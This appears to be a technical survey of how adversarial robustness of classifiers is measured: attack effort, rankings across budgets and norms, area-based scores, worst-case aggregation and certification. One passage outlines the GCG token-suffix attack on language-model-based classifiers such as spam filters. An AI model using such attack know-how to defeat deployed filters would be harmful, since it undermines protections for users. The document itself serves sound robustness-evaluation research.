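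Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points, while the original code starts from one. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the search reached the smaller budgets. So the 26% describes ART's defaults under this cap, and changing the setting might well close the gap. Without a cap, five starts should do at least as well as one.

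On ImageNet, the original code did badly. It used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's version used AutoAttack's ratio loss. This difference may be the cause. If so, it must matter much more for some networks than for others, because the two versions did about equally well on CIFAR-10. Whatever the cause, using the inventors' own code isn't a reliable safeguard.

Some programs crashed, one whenever the starting points didn't fool the network on every image and another when a label fell outside the expected range. The tester can see that something is wrong when a program crashes, but not when an attack runs to the end and finds perturbations that are larger than necessary. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of the benchmark, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise testers to check an implementation carefully before relying on it.

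No attack reached 100% optimality across the networks, so even the best one missed smaller changes that others found. This supports counting an input as robust only if several attacks fail on it. But the benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks and doesn't adapt them to particular defences.

### Ten steps against two hundred

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, kept the attack program the same and varied the number of steps. (The "budget" in their title is the attacker's effort, not ε.) They trained a linear head on each of 42 published image encoders, leaving the encoders unchanged. An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of features, and a linear head is a single layer that picks one of 100 ImageNet classes from a weighted sum of those features. They tested every encoder on the same 994 images, with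 an ℓ2 limit of ε = 0.25.

Both versions of the attack made ten searches per image, five with steps of a quarter of the budget and five with steps of a tenth. Each search had 10 steps in the short version and 200 in the long one. The short version took 100 gradient steps per image in total, but no single search moved very far. With the smaller steps, a search could move at most the length of the budget, and crossing the permitted region can take twice that.

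For 17 of the 42 encoders, the survival rate was at least 20 points lower under the long attack than under the short one. The rate for ViT-B/16 fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, while the rate for DINO ViT-S/16 fell by only 2.0 points.

These survival rates have an unusual definition. The attack only tries to raise the class that was runner-up on the clean image, and an image survives if that class hasn't overtaken the correct one. To check that this didn't drive the results, Huang and colleagues also ran an ordinary version of APGD that counts any wrong label. Five of the encoders:

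| Encoder | Survival after 10 steps | Survival after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 74.0% | 55.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 60.7% | 58.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | 55.5% | 28.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 39.8% | 38.1% |

A ranking based on the 10-step attack would have put two pairs of models in the wrong order. ConvNeXt-Small is nearly 16 points ahead of ResNet-18 after 10 steps but 10 points behind after 100. DeiT3 ViT-B/16 is 13 points ahead of EfficientNet-B0 after 10 steps but slightly behind after 100.

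The short attack's survival rate doesn't predict which encoders will lose the most later. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, on a scale from +1 (the two orderings are the same) to −1 (one is the reverse of the other). This may be partly because an encoder that has already fallen to 10% can't lose 20 more points, while an encoder with a high survival rate may be robust or may have only begun to show damage from the attack.

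### Drift and the margin identity

The short attack records more than whether each image survived, and some of that record does predict the later loss. Consider the margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus that of the original runner-up. The image survives as long as the margin stays above zero. Suppose an image has these values:

1. The margin is 6 before the attack.
2. The gradient at the original image predicts that the worst change within the budget will lower the margin by 4.
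3. A single full-size step in that direction actually lowers it by 3.
4. PGD with 10 steps lowers it by 5.

Dividing everything by the predicted drop of 4 puts networks with differently scaled scores on the same footing. It gives three numbers:

slack = 6/4 = 1.5

shortfall = (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25

drift = (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5

Slack is how much margin the image had to begin with. Shortfall is how far the single step fell short of the prediction. Drift is how much further the many-step attack got than the single step. The margin that remains, in the same units, is:

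remaining margin = slack + shortfall − 1 − drift = 1.5 + 0.25 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.25

Multiplying by 4 gives a margin of 1, the original 6 minus the drop of 5, so the image is still classified correctly. If 200 steps lower the margin by 7, drift rises to 1 and the remaining margin falls to −0.25, so the image is misclassified. Slack and shortfall stay the same because neither depends on the number of steps.

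Across the 42 encoders, the median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the later loss of survival. This is an empirical result that doesn't follow from the identity, which holds for any network by definition and doesn't imply that drift after 10 steps predicts anything about what happens after 200.

A plausible explanation is that an attack still gaining from turns in the gradient after 10 steps probably has more to gain. Large drift means the gradient turned as the image changed and PGD gained by following it. If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, its gradient never turns, so drift is zero. On 600 saved attacks, drift closely tracked the part of the gain that came from moving sideways from the original gradient direction.

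Drift could help testers who don't have time to run the long attack on every network. A tester with time for 11 long tests who chose the encoders with the most drift would have found 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Choosing the encoders with the highest survival rates would have found 5, about as many as choosing at random.

The correlation is uncertain because many of the encoders are closely related. When Huang and colleagues resampled whole families of encoders, the 95% interval ran from +0.42 to +0.95. On 11 encoders outside the original group, the correlation was +0.882.

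A bigger limitation is that almost none of these networks were trained for robustness, and the budgets were tiny. The study's ℓ∞ budget was 0.375/255, less than a tenth of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The researchers needed budgets this small to keep survival rates from falling close to zero. At 1/255, the median encoder survived on only about 6% of images after 10 steps, and the correlation between drift and later loss fell to +0.388.

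They also tested four adversarially trained encoders, and none scored lower at 200 attack steps than at 10. Few of these encoders' images were close to failing at this budget, so the result is weak evidence about the networks in robustness rankings. At 8/255, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost 4 points between 7 and 20 steps. The effect of attack effort on defended networks at ordinary budgets is therefore probably smaller than 50 points, but it isn't zero.

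### What the attack's path adds

PGD's path might contain other clues to robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step attacks on three copies of a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The accuracies come from the worst of three restarts:

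| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For the path measurements, the study used 3,000 correctly classified images per network and a single start. The average loss rose in much the same way on the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with their accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, and concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. But the loss curves come from attacks at 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at 0.2. At 0.1 the networks are only about 2 points apart, so one would expect similar curves.

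The result on gradient direction is more convincing because it compares the networks at the same budget. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the first step, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, which was slightly more robust. So a steady gradient doesn't by itself indicate robustness. This is consistent with the finding about drift, because drift measures how much margin the attack gains when the gradient turns, and a gradient can turn sharply without the attack gaining much.

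Durgule prefers a third measure, the step at which an image is first misclassified, and reports that it clearly separates the three networks. It does separate the ordinary network, which mostly fails immediately, from the other two. A clear separation between those two is hard to reconcile with their accuracies, which imply that about 85% and 89% of the initially correct images survive at 0.1. The measure is also closely tied to the score it is supposed to supplement, because counting the images that have not yet failed at each step gives the survival rate plotted against effort, apart from any images that fail and then recover.

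### Effort as a second axis

A robustness curve plots accuracy against the budget at one level of effort, but it is also useful to plot accuracy against effort at one budget. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) drew many such curves for text classifiers in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They built the classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, by replacing the output layer and training on tasks such as spam detection. The models ranged from 7.6 million to more than 10 billion parameters.

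Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text. In each round it uses the gradient to pick promising replacements for single tokens, tries them, and keeps the best. The ten-token limit is fixed, so the threat model stays the same however many rounds the attack runs. The success rate counts only texts that the classifier got right before the attack.

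The attack success rate rose smoothly with effort, for classifiers with and without adversarial training. Against one Pythia spam filter, attacks that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute per message succeeded about 50% of the time. After a small amount of adversarial training, attacks with the same effort succeeded less than 10% of the time, though longer attacks would still raise that rate. When the success rate is still rising, a score applies only to the level of effort at which it was measured, and two classifiers can be compared only at the same level.

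However, whether two attacks used the same effort depends on the unit. Larger Pythia models needed more rounds of attack to reach a given success rate, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number. In both families, attacks on larger models always took more arithmetic operations, because each pass through a larger model takes more. Howe and colleagues often divide the attacker's operations by those used in pretraining, which removes much of this advantage. Operation counts can also contain errors, and the published Pythia plots include a manual correction for a bug in the code that estimated them.

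They also fix the attacker's success rate, for example at 2%, and plot the effort needed to reach it. This is more practical than measuring accuracy at a fixed effort, which stops being informative once every classifier scores near 0% or 100%. The researchers had to choose a different attack strength for each task to avoid those extremes, so the success rates in their comparison of model sizes can't be compared between tasks.

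### Levelling off

A score at two or more levels of effort lets readers see whether the attack had finished. For ViT-B/16, Huang and colleagues give four levels, although the sets of images differ slightly and the 50-step attack used twice as many restarts:

| Steps per search | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 61% |
| 50 | about 17% |
| 200 | about 8% |
| 500 | about 6% |

Only the comparison with the 17% shows that the 61% is far too high. The curve flattens after 200 steps, which suggests that running this attack for longer would find few additional adversarial examples.

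An average can level off while some kinds of input are still failing. On five encoders, the researchers ran a 500-step attack on images that had survived 200 steps. Of the images with both a large shortfall and a large drift, 79 of 283 failed, compared with none of the 478 that had little of either. Zero failures in a sample of that size is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.77%.

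A completely flat curve is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a stuck attack also levels off. Under gradient masking, 10,000 steps of PGD may give the same score as 10. Adding steps can't show whether the network is robust or the attack is stuck, so the tester has to change the loss or switch to an attack that doesn't use gradients.

A report should give the number of steps and restarts, the step size, the loss, the library and its version, and any non-default settings. It should also give the number of forward and backward passes per input, because one 100-step attack may use several times as many as another. The report should give accuracy for at least two well-separated levels of effort, ideally a factor of ten or more apart. An input misclassified at the lower level should also count as misclassified at the higher one, because separate runs start from different random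 points and the longer run may miss an error that the shorter one found.

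## Rankings across budgets, norms and attacks

Even if an attack were perfect, so that measured and true robust accuracy were the same, a ranking of models by that accuracy would apply only to the budget, norm and kind of attack tested. How much the ranking changes under other conditions depends largely on which models are compared.

### Two curves that cross

A model's true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as the budget grows, but two models can lose accuracy at different rates. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, ran PGD on five small CIFAR-10 networks that share one design and differ in their training. The accuracies at three ℓ∞ budgets were:

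| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Its accuracy is 5 points higher than the robust loss's at 1/255 and 19 points lower at 8/255, so a tester who used only one of these budgets would prefer a different defence depending on which one it was. If accuracy falls in a straight line between the tested budgets, the two defences' curves cross at about 2/255. Both budgets are within the range researchers normally use for CIFAR-10.

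Testing at a few more budgets makes a misleading ranking less likely but can't rule it out. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, there exist a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is ahead at every budget in the first set and the other is ahead at every budget in the second. A classifier's curve drops only at the distances where inputs start to fail, so someone building a dataset can choose those distances to make the curves cross between the tested budgets, though real data is unlikely to produce such a contrived pattern.

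*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) had already proposed reporting the whole curve, but this wasn't common practice. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 used a single budget and only five examined budgets extensively. Using the same budget for training and testing is also risky, because training may move the decision boundary only just past that distance. This could explain why the slope of two of Risse and colleagues' curves changed near the training budget.

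### Thirty defences under four norms

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026) measured whole curves for 30 published defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 (labelled C1 to C20) and 10 for ImageNet (I1 to I10). They tested each on 1,000 images under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

Their tool is an ensemble of minimum-distance attacks that keeps the smallest successful change any of them finds for each image. They started from a pool of seven attacks, including a new version of APGD that shrinks its search radius after a success and widens it after a failure. They divided the effort among the attacks with a greedy procedure, which starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes whichever addition most improves AttackBench's optimality measure per extra pass through the network. It stops at a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image.

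The researchers chose the ensembles using 17 of the defences and checked them on the other 13, where average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points. At the usual budgets and 12,000 passes, the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 under ℓ2, on 10 under ℓ1 and on only 5 under ℓ∞, although AutoAttack's average advantage under ℓ∞ was just 0.2 points. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could still score too high.

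Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. As the budget changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

One of the ℓ2 reversals involves C19, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and C9, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At RobustBench's budget of 0.5, C19 keeps 70.3% accuracy and C9 only 58.9%. At larger budgets C9 is ahead, which a reader who saw only C19's 11-point lead at 0.5 would have no reason to expect.

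### Many rank changes, one late crossing

The study also reports only one ℓ∞ pair, I1 and I3, whose order reverses above the reference budget (the budget RobustBench uses). This is consistent with all ten ImageNet models changing rank, because the rank changes are counted over the whole range of budgets and the reversals only above the reference.

When two curves cross, two models move by one place each. For ten models to move at least two places each, there must be at least 20 such moves, and so at least ten crossings, leaving ties aside. If only one crossing is above the reference budget, at least nine are at or below it. This is plausible, because the ranking at very small budgets is close to a ranking by clean accuracy, and the most accurate models aren't always the most robust. The paper's introduction attributes the rank changes to budgets beyond the reference, which can't be right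 if only one pair crosses there.

The count of one may also be too low. At 8/255, C4 keeps 67.9% accuracy and C6 keeps 66.7%, but the area under C6's curve is about 5% larger. C6's curve must therefore be higher than C4's at some other budget, so the two curves cross, though the published tables don't show where.

Counting places also exaggerates small differences. At the reference budget, I3 leads the ImageNet models with 54.1%, while I9 has 54.0%, a difference of one image in 1,000. Some of the movement in the rankings is probably chance, and a table of gaps in percentage points would show how much of the movement matters.

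### An index measured against the best of the pool

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index as a ranking that needs no reference budget. It compares each model with an imaginary one that is as robust on every image as the best model in the pool. For each image, they take the largest of the models' distances, where a model's distance is the smallest change that fools it. The curve for these distances is the defence frontier, and the index is a ratio of areas:

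index = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier

The area under a curve equals the average distance, so a small example is easy to calculate. Suppose the pool contains models P and Q, and somebody then adds R. A distance of 0 means the model was wrong before the attack.

| Image | P | Q | R | Frontier of P and Q | Frontier of P, Q and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
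| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.75 | 7.5 |

At first, P's index is 4/4.75, or 0.84, and Q's is 0.63. Adding R to the pool lowers these to 0.53 and 0.40, although neither model has changed. An index of 0.84 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which other models are in the pool. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this, and have published a fixed pool so that new defences can be measured against the same frontier.

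The pool doesn't affect the order of P and Q, however, because every model's area is divided by the same number. The index ranks models in the same order as their average distances.

The example also shows a weakness of average distance. R gets half of the images wrong without any attack, but it has the highest index, 0.80, because its predictions on the other two are so hard to change. Q has the lowest index, even though at a budget of 2.5 it is right on every image while P and R are right on half. The index avoids the choice of a budget by weighting all budgets equally, including those far larger than any attacker might use.

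### What changes with the norm

The index is separate for each norm, so one model gets four ranks. The table gives the ranks of six of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences:

| Defence | Norm of the attacks in training | ℓ0 rank | ℓ1 rank | ℓ2 rank | ℓ∞ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
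| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The accuracies behind these ranks differ just as much. C6's accuracy is 66.7% at the usual ℓ∞ budget and 7.8% at the usual ℓ1 budget. C10 and C11 are the fairest comparison because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same earlier paper, one trained for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2. C10 ranks three places higher under ℓ∞, but C11 ranks at least 12 places higher under each of the other norms.

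The norm affects the rankings much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The same five ImageNet models take the top five places under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and three of them also take the top three under ℓ∞. Most of the difference between the datasets is probably because all ten ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, while the CIFAR-10 pool includes models trained for different norms.

A simple kind of classifier shows why a change of norm can reorder models at all. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted features and assigns a label according to whether the sum is positive or negative. The distance from an input to the decision boundary is then:

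ℓ2 distance = |sum| / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

ℓ∞ distance = |sum| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose one linear classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, and another puts 0.5 on each of four features. For an input where both weighted sums are 0.8, the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is 0.8 for both classifiers. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.8 for the first but only 0.4 for the second, because an ℓ∞ attacker can change all four features at once. Changing the norm therefore stretches each classifier's curve by its own factor. As Risse and colleagues point out, each curve keeps its shape, but two curves that cross under one norm may not cross under another.

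### Areas and the weights inside them

Several other scores compress a curve into one number, and most can be written in the same form:

score = ∫ w(ε) · A′(ε) dε

Here A′(ε) is robust accuracy at budget ε, and w(ε) is the weight the score gives that budget. Accuracy at a single budget puts all the weight on that budget, while the area under the robust accuracy curve spreads it over a range of budgets. The average certified radius is also an area under an accuracy curve, but it comes from proofs instead of attacks.

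The Accuracy-Robustness Area comes from Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. It is the area between a classifier's curve and the accuracy of naive guessing, so a classifier earns nothing at budgets where it does no better than chance. They measure the size of a change by its root mean square, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. If the curve falls in a roughly straight line, the area is a triangle:

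area ≈ ½ · S · (A − N)

where A is clean accuracy, N the accuracy of guessing, and S the size of change at which the classifier has no predictive power left. Their main example compares two CIFAR-10 networks:

| Clean accuracy | S | Triangle estimate | Measured area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.9% | 0.03 | 0.0121 | 0.0124 |
| 68.4% | 0.07 | 0.0204 | 0.0197 |

The 68.4% network's area is 59% larger, so it ranks first on this score. But its curve overtakes the 90.9% network's only at a budget of about 0.013. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 0.5/√3072, or 0.009 on this scale. A ranking at that budget would therefore put the 90.9% network first. By the triangle estimate, about three quarters of the 68.4% network's area lies beyond RobustBench's budget.

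Both rankings are defensible. Woods and colleagues say that a change of 0.013 would generally be invisible, which is a reason to consider budgets somewhat larger than 0.009. But someone who expects few attacks, or only small changes, would give up 22 points of clean accuracy for robustness they mostly don't need.

### An index built on a weak attack

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, use a simpler area, the Robustness Index:

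Robustness Index = (1/ε_max) · ∫ A′(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

This is the average accuracy over all budgets up to a maximum. They calculated it for two small networks, one that detects phishing websites and one that detects network intrusions. The maximum ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 times each feature's standard deviation.

The phishing detector had an index of 0.62 under the one-step fast gradient sign method and 0.76 under PGD. At the full budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 30% under the one-step attack and about 72% under PGD. PGD takes many steps, and a many-step attack doing less damage than a one-step attack is one of the five warning signs of a faulty test. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the result to how PGD's projection step interacts with feature scaling. The settings suggest more directly that PGD couldn't use most of the budget unless it began at a random point, because its ten steps of 0.01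 could move a feature by at most 0.1.

After adversarial training, the intrusion detector's clean accuracy was 0.73, but its index under PGD was 0.92. True robust accuracy starts at clean accuracy and never rises as the budget grows, so its average over budgets can't exceed 0.73. Either the attack corrected many of the detector's errors or the calculation is wrong. The reported gain of 0.19 from adversarial training under PGD is therefore not evidence of robustness.

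Reducing a curve to its area makes faults like these easier to miss. An area of 0.92 looks like a good score even if the curve rises with the budget, a fault that would be obvious in a plot.

### A minimum acceptable accuracy

An area also gives credit for accuracy that is too low to be useful. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, give the example of a handwriting reader for sorting mail. If more than 5% errors cost more than the machine saves, it makes no difference whether an attack reduces its accuracy to 80% or to 40%. They therefore set a minimum acceptable accuracy, τ, and count everything below it as zero:

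Expected Viable Performance = ∫ A′(ε) dε, from 0 to the budget at which accuracy first falls below τ

The choice of τ can change which model ranks higher. If we treat the two curves in Woods and colleagues' example as straight lines, the 90.9% network scores 0.0107 and the 68.4% network 0.0131 with τ at 50%. With τ at 60%, the order reverses, and the scores are 0.0086 and 0.0065. With τ at 70%, the 68.4% network scores zero because it is below 70% even without an attack.

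McCoppin and colleagues found the same pattern in four CIFAR-10 models. For a minimum above about 95%, the ordinary model was best. Between 85% and 95%, a model trained against small attacks was best. As the minimum fell further, the best models were those trained against progressively larger attacks.

For users with no minimum in mind, they suggest a default based on the number of classes C:

τ = 1/C + 0.5 · √( (1/C) · (1 − 1/C) )

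The formula gives a default minimum of 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. Meeting this minimum shows only that the classifier is noticeably better than chance. A mail sorter that reads ten digits would have a minimum of 25%, although the business in the example needs 95%.

### Who should choose the weights

| Score | Weight given to each budget |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at one budget | all on that budget |
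| Robustness Index | equal up to a chosen maximum, then none |
| Accuracy-Robustness Area | equal until accuracy reaches chance, counting only accuracy above chance |
| Defense Optimality Index | equal until the last image fails |
| Expected Viable Performance | equal until accuracy falls below the minimum, then none |

Even when an average gives every budget equal weight, the upper limit of the range can determine which method ranks first. In Risse and colleagues' example, an average over budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 puts the robust loss ahead of adversarial training by about 41% to 32%. An average from 1/255 to 2.5/255 puts adversarial training ahead by one point.

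As a more explicit alternative, McCoppin and colleagues weight each budget by its probability. The probabilities make sense if they describe uncertainty about the attacker's limit, or a mixture of attackers with different limits, because an attacker who can make changes of up to 8/255 has no reason to stop at a random point below that. If 80% of attackers are limited to 1/255, 15% to 4/255 and 5% to 8/255, adversarial training has an expected accuracy of 54.8% and the robust loss 53.4%. If the three groups are equal in size, the robust loss has the higher expected accuracy, at 42% compared with 34%.

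These probabilities, like the minimum accuracy, depend on who is likely to attack and how much harm an error does, so the organisation that runs the classifier should set them, and should do so before seeing the results. The developer of a defence is poorly suited to choose them, because when two curves cross, the choice of probabilities can favour either one.

### Averages and worst cases over attacks

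Testers who run several attacks at the same budget have to combine the results as well. Suppose attack 1 fools a classifier on 30% of the inputs and attack 2 fools it on a different 30%:

| Share of inputs | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | error | correct | no |
| 30% | correct | error | no |
| 40% | correct | correct | yes |

Suppose a classifier is correct on every clean input, and two attacks each fool it on 30% of inputs, with no overlap. Its accuracy is 0.70 under each attack, so the mean and the minimum are both 0.70. But an attacker who tries both attacks on each input succeeds on 60% of them, so worst-case accuracy is 0.40. If both attacks fooled the classifier on the same 30%, the mean and minimum would be unchanged, but worst-case accuracy would be 0.70. Calculating worst-case accuracy therefore requires the results for each input.

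Choosing between the mean and the worst case can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second classifier keeps 60% under each attack and fails on the same inputs both times. It has a lower mean than the first classifier, 0.60 against 0.70, but a higher worst case, 0.60 against 0.40.

Tang and colleagues use the per-input rule for the Worst-Case Attack Robustness in their ImageNet benchmark. Under AutoAttack alone, ViTAE-S ranked first and ViT-B/32 second. Under the worst case over several attacks, the two swapped places, while DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 stayed third and fourth. Tang and colleagues describe this score as a lower bound on robustness against multiple attacks, but it is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, like any result from attacks.

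Scoring by the worst case is right when one attacker can choose among the methods, as is normally true of attacks within a single threat model. A mean is reasonable when each method belongs to a different attacker who can't use the others, and it should be weighted by each attacker's share of the traffic.

### Attacks that training did not include

Even a worst case over many attacks covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, argue that real attackers are unlikely to limit themselves to small norm-bounded perturbations and will change their methods over time. They built an ImageNet test, ImageNet-UA, from attacks that aren't used to train the defence, including four new ones. The defences of the time had little robustness to these attacks, and the usual ℓ∞ test measured only a narrow part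 of a model's robustness.

The CIFAR-10 ranks above show the same pattern within the four norms, since C6 and C16 each lead under the norm they trained for and do badly under most others. But a classifier may do badly under an unfamiliar attack because that attack is stronger at the budget the tester chose, not because training overfitted to the familiar one. There is no exact way to match an ℓ1 budget to an ℓ∞ budget, let alone to a change of colour or a rotation.

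*Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial inputs, reviews attempts to improve robustness. One approach trains models on altered images, limiting the changes by a learned measure of how different two images look to a person. The resulting models resist several kinds of small change, including norm-bounded attacks, spatial distortions and changes of colour. Another approach avoids adversarial training but greatly reduces clean accuracy. Most of this research concerns changes that people can't see, although an attacker may be willing to make visible ones.

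### Worst changes and random changes

Some users care less about deliberate attacks than about noise, and a ranking for one purpose may be wrong for the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare 229 trained models on both. Their measure of probabilistic robustness is the chance that a correctly classified input stays correct under a random change within the budget. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with random ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03 (close to 8/255):

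| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Survival under random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.00% | 99.12% |
| With PGD attacks | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% |

The ordinary network misclassifies every image under AutoAttack. Random changes of similar size cause errors on about one in 40 of the images it originally classified correctly, because harmful changes are rare.

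Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random changes "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. That is true of the survival rate in the last column, but not always of accuracy over all images, which is the survival rate multiplied by clean accuracy:

| Training | Random changes up to 0.03 | Random changes up to 0.12 |
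|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| With PGD attacks | 83.5% | 79.5% |

PGD training is 9 points worse than ordinary training under small random changes and 35 points better under large ones, so these curves cross as well. The network trained with random noise is the better choice for someone who expects slight sensor noise and no attackers, even though its accuracy under AutoAttack is zero.

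The benchmark also has a composite score, which adds up clean accuracy, both kinds of robustness, training time and the gap between training and test results. Each measure is first rescaled so that the worst method in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1. With equal weights, adversarial training methods rank highest. Unlike the Defense Optimality Index, a score of this kind can change the order of two methods when a third is added to the pool.

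A score could add just two measures, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, each rescaled from 0 to 1 across the pool of methods. Method P has 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, and method Q has 94% and 45%. If clean accuracy in the pool runs from 80% to 95% and robust accuracy from 0% to 50%, P scores 1.67 and Q scores 1.83. Adding a method with 20% clean accuracy widens the clean-accuracy range, so Q's 4-point advantage counts for less and P leads by 1.93 to 1.89.

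### When one number is enough

If one model's curve is at or above another's at every budget, no weighted average of accuracies can rank it lower, whatever the weights. Neither can Expected Viable Performance, because raising accuracy at any budget never lowers that score.

Scionis and colleagues show that C9's ℓ∞ curve after 4,000 passes per image is already below C6's after 12,000 at every budget. More passes could only lower C9's curve further, so there is no need to finish its test. This assumes that 12,000 passes were enough for C6, since a better attack might lower its curve too.

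A single number is also defensible for curves that cross if the threat model and the use are fixed. If changing more than 30 words would make a spam message useless to the spammer, the filter's accuracy under attack should be measured at 30 words, and a crossing at 50 words doesn't matter. RobustBench is likewise a reasonable measure of progress because everyone has agreed to work on the same norm and budget. It is a poor guide to choosing a model for a use with a different norm or budget.

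When the attacker's limit is uncertain and the curves cross within the plausible range, a single number hides the choice the user has to make. For the first example in this section, it would be enough to say instead that adversarial training is better below about 2/255 and the robust loss is better above it.

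## Proofs and scores that need no attack

A classifier that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by proving that no allowed change to an input can alter the classifier's answer, or by estimating robustness from measurements of the network itself. A correct proof gives a lower bound on robustness that no later attack can overturn. An estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound, so its usefulness depends on the evidence that it tracks real robustness.

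### Why exact robust accuracy is out of reach

Many neural networks consist mostly of ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the same units always stayed on, the network would be a weighted sum of its inputs, and finding the worst change would be a routine calculation. But changing the image can switch units on and off. If 30 units can be either on or off within the budget, there are up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and with 300 units there are up to 10⁹⁰. Good solvers rule out many combinations at once, but no known method avoids this exponential growth in every case.

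Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that exact methods had not worked on networks larger than about 100,000 units. Even at that size, the methods worked only on networks trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

Faster methods either prove that an input is safe or give no verdict. Interval bound propagation, for example, computes a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose two units both take the value x, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the next layer subtracts one unit's value from the other's. The result is always 0, but the method treats the two ranges separately, so it computes a range from −1 to 1 and may fail to certify an input that no attack could break.

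### Certificates from noisy votes

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size, because it needs only their answers. It turns an ordinary classifier into a "smoothed" one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

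Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p′ the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the winner, where:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′) )

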